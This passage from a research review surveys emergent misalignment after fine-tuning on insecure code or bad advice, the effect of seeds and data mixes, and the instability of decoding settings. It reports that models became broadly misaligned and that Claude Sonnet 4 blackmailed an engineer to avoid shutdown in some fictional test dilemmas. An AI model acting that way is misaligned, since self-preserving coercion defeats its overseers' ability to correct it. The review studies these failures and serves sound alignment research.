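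The secure-code control separates the effect of the security holes from that of fine-tuning on code. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used the datasets of Betley and colleagues on four models and had GPT-4o score 30 answers to each of the eight questions, with 100 as fully aligned:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
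|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code lowered every score substantially, but secure code also lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 11 points. This harmless data had a larger side effect when Costa and Vicente asked the models to answer a morality questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 percent after secure code and 73 percent after insecure code. On a personality questionnaire, secure code made almost no difference (30 percent before and 27 percent after), while insecure code raised the share to 60 percent. A researcher who used only the personality questionnaire would have missed the effect of the harmless data.

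Emergent misalignment is less consistent in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 of them on secure and insecure code, nearly all with two random seeds, and scored their completions of 240 sentences from 0 to 10. Some of the differences between the secure and insecure versions were:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
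| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | −0.37 |

Only the first two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. The next three showed a significant effect only with the second seed, although Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the threshold with the first (p = 0.051). A study with one run per model could have reported two affected models or five, depending on the seed.

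Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models were more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no clear relationship with size in eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest average shift of the eight, although insecure code had not affected it in Schreiber and Goldstein's study. Differences in training data may explain much of this disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 of their models became misaligned. However, some of their test sentences concern safety and harm, which the medical data also covers.

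Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, such as deception and discrimination. If the rate of one kind rises from $r$ to $r'$, they report

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

so a rise from 50 to 60 percent gives 0.2, a fifth of the possible increase. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no change. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions of Betley and colleagues, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind. Insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, averaged over the models, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Two training sets can therefore appear equally harmless by the usual measure and still lead to different behaviour. Each of these models had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

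### How many wrong answers does it take?

Real training data usually contains mostly correct examples and some wrong ones. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, and varied the share of wrong answers from 10 to 90 percent. Some errors were obvious and others subtle. They tested each model on at most about 100 questions from the subject it was fine-tuned on, and on unrelated questions that might draw out harmful answers.

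| Wrong answers in training | Code: poor or dangerous | Finance: dangerous (obvious errors) | Unrelated: harmful after finance, obvious errors | Unrelated: harmful after finance, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 51 | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 49% | 72 | 22.5% | 38.9% |

The figures for dangerous finance answers are counts out of about 100. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that at least half the data must be correct for a model to behave reliably. The code models gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions, whatever share of their data was correct.

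Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about smaller shares of wrong data. In the abstract, they write that shares of 10 to 25 percent "dramatically degrade" performance in the subject, but in the results section they call the effects insignificant. The counts of dangerous answers fit the results section better. "Excellent" ratings in finance fell from 89 for the original GPT-4o to 16 with 10 percent wrong data, but they trained no model on entirely correct answers, so fine-tuning itself may have caused the drop. Their table of harmful unrelated answers for health has the same figures as the one for finance, which looks like a copying error. They ran each mixture with three seeds, but their tables for code, finance and health don't show how much results varied between seeds.

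Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran a similar experiment at OpenAI, also with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples, and found different thresholds. Misalignment on unrelated questions appeared when 25 percent of the examples contained subtly wrong health advice, or when 75 percent contained insecure code. The threshold depends on the subject and probably also on the test, since Ouyang and colleagues generated answers at temperature 0, which hides harmful answers that a model gives only occasionally.

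A low rate of bad behavior can also mean that the test used the wrong prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a model trained on bad data diluted with good data can behave well on standard questions but badly when the prompt resembles the bad training data. There is no safe percentage of bad data that a researcher could apply to another dataset.

### Training on cases like the test

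Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had the opposite problem when they tried to make good behaviour spread. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a test made up of fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22 percent of cases.

They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15 percent. It fell to 3 percent when the answers also contained explicit reasoning about ethics, and to 1 percent with about 85 million tokens of such data. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

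A different dataset of only 3 million tokens produced the same improvement on the test. In these conversations, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The resulting model also did better on the audits than the models trained on test-like dilemmas. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate on the test was 19 percent, close to where it started, so the subject alone does not explain the improvement.

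Other training data unlike the test also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The evidence comes from one company's models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues note that other developers' models may respond differently. Still, it shows that a model can improve greatly on one test and change little elsewhere, even when every training example is correct.

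### Why some changes spread and others stay local

One explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthens whichever of them fits the examples. Bad car advice fits a reckless adviser, who would also give bad advice about money. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-4o, using a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recurring patterns. One pattern, active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters, became stronger in all the misaligned models they examined. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed those answers.

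The context of the training examples also seems to affect how widely the learned behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) compares 120 models trained with different opening instructions. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other contexts, while behaviour learned under instructions further from the model's default character tended to stay with those instructions. This result is a correlation found in two models.

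Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between how often a trained behaviour appears inside its own subject, $r_{\text{in}}$, and outside it, $r_{\text{out}}$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{out}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 93 percent becomes 1.48. Roughly the same line fitted Qwen and Llama models of several sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so when these changes reduced the spread of the behaviour, they did so mainly because the model had learned it less well. Training only the later layers changed the slope, so unsafe behaviour spread less for the same amount of learning.

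This result and Schreiber and Goldstein's can both hold, although they seem to conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early usually prevented misalignment, even though the model had by then learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. With invented values of $a=-3$ and $b=1$, a rate of 93 percent inside the subject corresponds to 6 percent outside it, and 99.9 percent corresponds to 54 percent. Misalignment would then seem to appear suddenly at the end of training, although the model had followed the same line throughout. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a model as safe when it did not differ significantly from its secure-code control, and that test could miss a small effect.

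The starting model also influences the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different values, then gave both identical fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values.

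What looks like an effect of content can also come from a simpler difference, such as length. Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly fast recovery in Qwen2.5-14B. About 40 examples of good financial advice undid the effect of bad advice and seemed to protect the model against more of it. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. Their main experiments used one model and one dataset, so they do not show that length explains the recovery in GPT-4o.

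Many of these studies reuse the same few datasets. Costa and Vicente trained on the original code examples, and Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their runs with different seeds but the same examples. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing a new sample. They had GPT-4o write new insecure answers to the original coding requests and new bad advice in eight other subjects, and misalignment appeared each time. But the same model wrote all of that data from similar instructions. When they fine-tuned on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

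## How much of the variation is chance in training?

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one model on each of two subsets of 500 abstracts, and the models' accuracies differ by five percentage points. The gap may come from chance in training instead of the examples. If accuracy across repeated runs on one subset has a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\text{run}}$. With a $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ of 3 points, about a quarter of pairs trained on the same subset would differ by five points or more.

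Using the same random seed for both subsets gives both runs the same initial weights, but it does not remove chance differences between them, because the same shuffle applied to different examples still produces a different sequence.

### Initial weights and data order

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much results varied between runs on the same data. They used BERT, an early model with 340 million parameters that labels texts instead of writing them. Fine-tuning BERT adds a final layer that turns its output into a label, and the 2,048 weights in this layer start at random values. On each of three small datasets, the team trained a model for every combination of 25 sets of initial weights and 25 orders of the training examples, which made 625 runs per dataset. They also did 225 runs on a larger dataset, for a total of 2,100.

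On RTE, a task with 2,500 training examples about whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 percentage points. On SST, which has 67,000 sentences from film reviews, it was 0.28 points. The best RTE run reached 77.3 percent, about seven points above published results for the same model, although only the seeds had changed. Part of the spread on the small datasets came from failed runs, which did no better than always giving the most common label.

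The grid also shows how much variation remains when one of the two factors stays fixed. The figures are average standard deviations of each task's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| What varies | MRPC (paraphrases) | RTE | CoLA (grammar) | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data order only | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.0028 |
| Initial weights only | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.0024 |
| Both | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.0028 |

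Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two factors contribute about equally. The table also implies that they interact strongly. Let the total variance be $V_W+V_O+V_{WO}$, for the initial weights, the order, and their interaction. Fixing the weights leaves $V_O+V_{WO}$, and fixing the order leaves $V_W+V_{WO}$. For RTE this gives

$$V_{WO}\approx 0.066^2+0.067^2-0.069^2\approx 0.0041$$

out of a total of 0.0048, or about 86 percent. An order that works well with one set of initial weights may therefore fail with another. The estimate is rough, because the table averages standard deviations instead of variances. Each combination also had only one run, so any other randomness in training counts as interaction. Some seeds were still better on average. One set of initial weights ranked among the top three on all four tasks.

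An interaction this strong makes it risky to study one factor while holding the others at a single setting. In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher and colleagues address this by varying the factor they want to measure, such as the choice of labelled examples, the data order or the initial weights, and averaging over many settings of the others. They conclude that earlier studies contradicted each other partly because they ignored interactions and credited effects to the wrong factor. For example, earlier work had found that models which learn from examples in the prompt are sensitive to the order of those examples, but this did not hold consistently, and the effect also depended on the number of categories and the number of examples in each. Similarly, comparing two subsets under one seed shows only how they compare under that seed.

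The sources of chance are slightly different for models that write text. Full fine-tuning of such a model usually adds no new layer, so no weights start at random values, but the order of the examples still varies. With LoRA, the initial values of the added weights vary too.

### Stable scores, unstable labels

Better training recipes reduce the spread in scores. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) trained BERT for five passes through the data instead of three, and kept the version from each run that did best on validation data. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation of RTE accuracy was only 1.8 points. But on average, two runs still gave different labels to 13.8 percent of the examples.

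The two kinds of stability don't always improve together. On MRPC, the standard deviation of the F1 score was 1.2 points and the average disagreement was 9.1 percent. Mixout, a technique that randomly restores some of the pretrained weights during training, cut the standard deviation to 0.7 points but disagreement only to 8.8 percent.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found the same pattern in RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, which they fine-tuned with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Four of the tasks show the range:

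| Task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Labels that differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3.2% |
| BoolQ | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% |
| WiC | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% |
| RTE (SuperGLUE version) | 69.6% | 18.22 | 28.2% |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, about one answer in 19 changed from one run to another, but accuracy hardly moved because each model gained about as many correct answers as it lost. The large spread on RTE probably reflects failed runs, since two runs near 47 percent and three near 85 percent would produce almost exactly this mean and standard deviation. Runs tended to agree more on tasks with larger training sets, but the correlation across tasks was only 0.41.

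Zhou and colleagues report that two runs on MRPC were both correct on only 52.3 percent of the cases, which must be a mistake. Average accuracy was 90.3 percent, and two models with that average must both be correct on more than 80 percent of the cases.

Repeating a run with the same seed does not reveal this variation. Fauber fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on a million molecules three times with the same seed and settings. Each time, the model got 44 percent of the chemical names exactly right, and the other scores were also identical to two decimal places. With three different seeds, it got 42, 44 and 44 percent right.

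### A comparison of two training sets with three seeds

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, asked which mathematics problems are most useful for fine-tuning Qwen3-8B. They proposed using problems that the model gets wrong at first but solves when it can try again. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on such problems and, for comparison, another on problems that the model already solves. They used LoRA and 616 examples for each copy. On 106 new problems that the original model had failed, the first copy solved 45.3 percent and the second 40.6 percent, a difference of five problems.

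They then repeated the training with three seeds:

| Training set | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on a further attempt | 46.2 | 41.5 | 49.1 | 45.6 | 3.8 |
| Already solved | 39.6 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 0.5 |

All three runs on the proposed training set beat all three runs on the other. If the sets were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20, so the selection probably did help. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Depending on the seeds, a study with one run per set could have found a gap of anything from 1.9 to 10.4 points. The average gap is 6.3 points with a standard error of

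$$\sqrt{\frac{3.8^2}{3}+\frac{0.5^2}{3}}\approx 2.2$$

With so few runs, the 95 percent interval stretches from about −3 to 16 points.

The runs also varied much more on one training set than on the other. Three runs per set are too few to be sure of this, but the choice of data may affect the spread between runs as well as the average. A researcher who measures the spread on one subset should be careful about assuming it holds for another.

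Training with more seeds does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test problems. He and colleagues also trained a model on randomly chosen correct solutions, which scored 31.1 percent on these 106 problems, compared with 40.6 percent for the model trained on already-solved problems. On a second set of 106 problems of the same kind, the model trained on random solutions did better, scoring 34.9 percent to the other model's 30.2 percent.

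### Recognising a training run from its text

The studies so far compare scores and labels. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, compared generated text and varied the training run while keeping the data the same. Most of their experiments concern pretraining. They trained models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text, then had each model continue the first 50 characters of a million web pages, sampling without a cut-off such as top-p.

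A classifier then had to say which of three models had written a text it had not seen before. Guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time. One classifier used only the counts of words and word parts. The other was DeBERTa, a pretrained language model that can also use word order and context. The last two rows of the table come from a separate fine-tuning experiment:

| What differed between the three models | Word counts | DeBERTa |
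|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Random seed (initial weights and data order) | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Initial weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuning: data order only | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| Fine-tuning: base model only | 38.4% | 40.8% |

A different seed was therefore enough to leave a recognisable trace in the text, even though the three models scored almost the same on six tests of common-sense reasoning, with averages of 52.3, 51.4 and 52.2 percent. Most of the trace was in the word frequencies, since DeBERTa did only slightly better than the word counts. In pretraining, changing only the data order affected word frequencies more than changing only the initial weights, and about as much as changing both.

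The classifier identifies the right model from one text only 46.1 percent of the time. But if its mistakes were independent and split evenly between the two wrong models, its most common answer over 100 texts would be right about 98 percent of the time.

Differences in seed are still much harder to detect in a model's text than differences in data and design. When Suzuki and colleagues compared six public models of about 7 billion parameters from different developers, a DeBERTa classifier identified the right one 85.0 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. They also trained some models with different seeds on a trillion tokens, and these became harder to tell apart as training went on, whether they differed in data order or in initial weights.

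The fine-tuning experiment is closer to what most researchers do. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned billion-parameter models for one pass on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. When the models shared a base model and differed only in the order of the examples, a classifier identified them with 40.3 percent accuracy. When the order was the same but the base models had been pretrained with different seeds, accuracy was 40.8 percent. If a researcher fine-tuned three such models on different random subsets and a classifier identified them 40 percent of the time, this would not be evidence that the subsets mattered, because shuffling one dataset gives about the same accuracy.

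Suzuki and colleagues consider differences in word frequency "unlikely to cause significant practical issues", though this depends on how the model is used. A model that extracts temperatures from papers can choose slightly different words without harm, but a study that counts words in generated text would be measuring these differences.

### Equally accurate models that contradict each other

Hamman and colleagues studied predictions from tables of the kind that banks and hospitals keep. They turned each row into text, with a sentence like "The age is 42" for every column, and fine-tuned two older models, T0 and FLAN-T5, to predict a category such as good or bad credit. The models learned from only 64, 128 or 512 examples. In each setting, they trained 40 models with different seeds and allowed an error rate at most two percentage points above that of a reference model. Some of the results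 for T0, fine-tuned with a method that trains only a few added weights, were:

| Dataset | Training examples | Mean accuracy | Arbitrariness | Average pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 64 | 71% | 18% | 6% |
| German Credit | 512 | 72% | 23% | 7% |
| Heart | 64 | 78% | 6% | 2% |
| Heart | 512 | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| Car | 64 | 81% | 19% | 6% |
| Car | 512 | 94% | 8% | 2% |

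At least two of the models trained on 512 examples gave different answers for nearly a quarter of the credit cases, though on average two models disagreed on only 7 percent of the cases. More training examples reduced disagreement on the Car data and increased it on the Heart data. LoRA gave similar results. A few figures for other datasets conflict with the definitions. For Diabetes with 128 examples, the paper reports an arbitrariness of 13 percent and a discrepancy of 17 percent, but discrepancy cannot exceed arbitrariness, because every label that counts towards discrepancy also counts towards arbitrariness.

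Looking for low-probability predictions was a good way to find the unstable cases in the Diabetes data with 128 examples, where a model's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.93 (ignoring the sign) with pairwise disagreement. On the Car data, the correlation was only 0.26. An experiment with points on a plane suggests a reason. The fine-tuned models learned the overall pattern, but their predictions changed suddenly in small patches, even in regions where they should have been confident. The patches were in different places for each seed, so one model could be confident about a point that another model labelled differently.

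### Local stability

Hamman and colleagues propose a way to detect such cases with a single trained model. They slightly change the numbers that represent the input inside the model (its embedding) and see whether the prediction holds. If $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted label and $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are $k$ random points close to $x$, the local stability is

$$S(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}f(x_i)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|f(x)-f(x_i)\right|$$

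The formula simplifies to the model's confidence minus twice the average drop in confidence at the nearby points, where a rise counts as zero. Suppose a model gives two inputs a probability of 0.95. At three points near the first input, it gives 0.94, 0.96 and 0.92, so the stability is 0.92. At three points near the second, it gives 0.95, 0.40 and 0.60, so the stability is 0.35.

With 128 training examples, local stability correlated more strongly with pairwise disagreement than confidence did on five of the six datasets, reaching 0.91 on the Car data. The exception was German Credit, where the correlation was 0.54 for local stability and 0.57 for confidence. Computing local stability is also much faster than retraining. For one dataset, training 100 models took 456 minutes, while training one model and computing local stability for the whole test set took 24 minutes.

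The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the average prediction over all the models that fine-tuning could have produced. Then, for any margin $\epsilon$ above a certain minimum,

$$\Pr\left(\bar f(x)\ge S(x)-\epsilon\right)\ge 1-\exp\left(-\frac{k\epsilon^2}{32}\right)$$

The proof assumes that the fine-tuned models are correct on average, meaning their mean prediction equals a target function. It also assumes that near $x$ each model's predictions and slopes stay close to those of the target function, and that none of the curves bends too sharply. The minimum margin depends on how well these assumptions hold, and nobody can compute it from the trained model.

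In practice the guarantee is weak. With the 30 nearby points that Hamman and colleagues used and a margin of 0.5, the formula gives a guaranteed probability of only 21 percent. A probability of 95 percent with a margin of 0.1 would require about 9,600 points. The guarantee also applies only to the average model, so a particular retrained model may still give another answer, and a low stability score proves nothing. The case for the method therefore rests on the correlations, which come from models trained with different seeds. Hamman and colleagues expect the minimum margin to be large when the training data changes a lot. Local stability may help find labels that depend on the training run, but Hamman and colleagues have not shown that it finds labels that depend on the choice of subset.

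They also applied the measure to about 100,000 hospital records and classed 20 percent of the test predictions as confident but unstable. They did not check this by retraining. Their breakdown also puts 22 percent of the predictions below 0.75 in confidence and above 0.75 in stability, which is impossible because the stability score, by definition, can never be higher than the confidence.

### Fifty pretraining runs

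The strongest evidence that training is stable comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which studied ten pretraining runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. All 50 runs used the same 300 billion tokens of English text, but the seed changed the initial weights and how the software combined documents into batches.

Models of the same size mostly improved at the same points in training and ended with similar scores. Their internal representations of grammar and meaning also developed similarly. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size. Their loss suddenly jumped during training, and their final scores were lower. They had begun to differ from the other runs well before their scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final scores reliably, so the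 early signs would not have saved much computation.

The individual answers were less stable than the scores. To compare the multiple-choice answers of two runs, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the runs agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. If each of four options is equally common, chance agreement is 25 percent, and two runs with a kappa of 0.5 agree on 62.5 percent of the questions. They would give different answers to the rest, although their average scores are close. These models are very small by current standards and often wrong, which leaves more room for disagreement than there would be with a stronger model.

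Measures of gender bias also varied considerably between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this variation comes more from unreliable tests, some with few or poorly written questions, than from real differences in bias.

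## How much depends on the base model and the generation settings?

After choosing a training subset, a researcher still has to choose a base model, a decoding method and the wording of the prompt, and another researcher could reasonably make each choice differently. Some of these choices change a text's appearance much more than its content, but others can change the finding.

### Differences between models

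In *Characterizing LLM scientific concept generation*, Ahmadpour (2026) asked seven models to describe new concepts in physics, biology, mathematics, philosophy and economics. The three prompts were to invent a concept, report a discovery and propose a theoretical framework. Each model wrote 50 texts for each combination of field, prompt and temperature, and 9,666 remained after filtering.

For each of 39 measures, Ahmadpour ranked all $N$ texts and compared the models' average ranks with the Kruskal–Wallis statistic, $H$. The size of the effect is

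$$\epsilon^2=\frac{H}{N-1}$$

which is the share of the variance in ranks that lies between models. These are the medians for four of the seven models, with the effect size across all seven:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 | Gemma-3-27B | ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 49 | 20 | 123 | 16 | 0.54 |
| Words per sentence | 11.7 | 16.6 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 0.47 |
| Sentences | 91 | 35 | 167 | 54 | 0.38 |
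| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.358 | 0.469 | 0.24 |
| Distance from the field's centre (GTE embeddings) | 0.262 | 0.289 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.09 |
| Distance from the field's centre (MPNet embeddings) | 0.516 | 0.546 | 0.490 | 0.524 | 0.02 |

Structure therefore differed far more than meaning, as Ahmadpour measured it, but the measure of meaning is narrow. It is the distance between a text's embedding and the average embedding of 31 reference concepts from the same field. Two texts can be equally far from that average and describe unrelated ideas, so the small effect shows only that the models' texts were about equally far from the reference concepts. The study's four embedding models also ranked the texts by distance in only moderately similar orders, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.67. The prompt affected one of these distances more (ε² = 0.19) than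 the choice of model affected any of them.

A classifier can detect differences that such averages miss. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one to identify whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent after another model had rephrased or translated the texts, so the models differed in more than word choice. Four sizes of Qwen2.5, which share much of their training, were harder to tell apart, with an accuracy of 59.8 percent compared with 25 percent for guessing.

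### Does a base model's style survive fine-tuning?

Those comparisons mix the effect of the base model with the effect of everything its developer did afterwards, and that second effect can be large. Sun and colleagues found that a classifier could tell the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B from the instruction-tuned version 96.8 percent of the time. To isolate the base model's effect, a researcher has to fine-tune several base models on the same examples and compare the results.

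Suzuki and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to base models that differed only in their pretraining seed, and a classifier then told them apart only a little better than chance. Base models from different developers may keep more of their own styles, because they differ in much more than size, and even a difference in size was easier to detect before fine-tuning than a difference in seed. Mansour and Heckel's results are consistent with this. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers, and its answers remained fairly easy to tell from GPT-4o's. Some of Qwen's own habits may have survived, though the model may also just have imitated GPT-4o imperfectly.

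How much the base model matters depends on what is being measured. In LABOR-LLM, the 7B and 13B models predicted workers' next jobs almost equally well. But in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, training on insecure code misaligned DeepSeek-V3.1 with both seeds and had no consistent effect on Llama-3.3-70B.

### What temperature and top-p do to one token

Suppose a model has read "we annealed the films at 450 °C for two hours" and is about to write the duration. Five tokens are plausible, and the software applies the temperature before any top-p cut-off, as is common:

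| Next token | Score | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 1.0 | τ = 1.0, after top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 3.0 | 0.924 | 0.607 | 0.510 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.076 | 0.297 | 0.309 | 0.331 |
| 120 | 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.122 |
| one | 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.042 | removed |
| three | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.025 | removed |

At a temperature of 1.0, the top three tokens have a total probability of 0.933, so top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps them and removes the two wrong durations. At 0.7, "two" and "2" together reach 0.903, so "120" is removed too. At 0.2, "two" alone reaches 0.9, so sampling with this top-p gives the same result as greedy decoding.

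The temperature affects the wording here much more than the stated duration. At temperature 1.0 without top-p, two runs pick the same token only 37 percent of the time. But "two hours", "2 hours" and "120 minutes" are the same duration, so if the model completes each phrase sensibly, the runs agree on the value 87 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature reduces the chance of a wrong duration from 6.7 percent to almost nothing. If "three" had the highest score, lowering the temperature would instead make the model give the wrong duration nearly every time.

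### Where temperature mattered little

Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, tested nine temperatures from 0 to 2 on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old models. One task was to extract the number of people randomised in a clinical trial from its abstract, for 996 trials. The results for GPT-4o include the following, where the last column is the product of the other two:

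| Temperature | Valid number returned | Within 1% of the true number, among valid answers | Within 1%, among all abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| 1.0 | 98.8% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| 1.5 | 98.7% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| 1.75 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 2.0 | 89.2% | 95.3% | 85.0% |

Temperature made almost no difference up to 1.5. Above that, the model more often added nonsense to its answer or wrote only nonsense. The valid answers seem to improve at 2.0, but Windisch and colleagues suggest that the difficult abstracts produced the invalid answers and so dropped out of the score.

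In the other task, the models classified 900 abstracts by whether they reported a randomised trial and whether they were about cancer. GPT-4o's F1 score for randomised trials stayed between 0.956 and 0.960 at every temperature.

Both tasks have short answers, and the abstract usually contains the necessary information, so the correct token is probably much more likely than any other. Windisch and colleagues also compared only total scores between temperatures, which can hide changes on individual abstracts.

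Temperature has a clearer effect on longer texts. In Ahmadpour's study, only GPT-4.1 and Gemma were run at all three temperatures (0.7, 1.0 and 1.3), so their separate results are more informative than the pooled ones, which mix the effects of temperature and model. Within GPT-4.1, temperature had a rank correlation of 0.77 with how improbable the text was under GPT-2 and 0.44 with the variety of its vocabulary, but only 0.20 with the density of technical terms. Gemma changed in the same direction but much less, with its average sentence growing from 17.5 to 18.0 words.

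Text sampled at different temperatures is also much harder to tell apart than text from different models. When Sun and colleagues sampled Llama-3.1-8B at five temperatures between 0 and 1, a classifier identified the correct temperature 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 97.1 percent for identifying which of five chatbots wrote a text.

### An experiment on combining causal maps

Researchers often set the temperature to zero, hoping to make their results repeatable. Flandre, Daumas and Giabbanelli (2026), in *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling*, tested how well this works. They kept the temperature at its minimum and varied the prompt, the model and, in a second experiment, the decoding method.

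The task was to combine causal maps, diagrams in which links connect factors such as physical activity and obesity. They split a published map of obesity into three parts and had six commercial models reconnect each pair of parts by three methods:

- Direct linking asks the model for links between the two maps.
- Concept expansion first asks for related concepts, then for links.
- Tree search takes the concepts of one map, asks for related ones, and repeats this with the answers in the hope of reaching the other map.

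Every prompt element, such as an example or an explanation of the task, was either present or absent, and they tested all the combinations. This factorial design shows whether one element changes the effect of another. They ran each combination five times and compared the resulting sets of links, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared links divided by the number of links in either set:

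$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

| Method | Prompt versions | Average similarity of repeated runs | Identical pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct linking | 32 | 0.998 | 99.8% |
| Concept expansion | 64 | 0.9996 | 99.9% |
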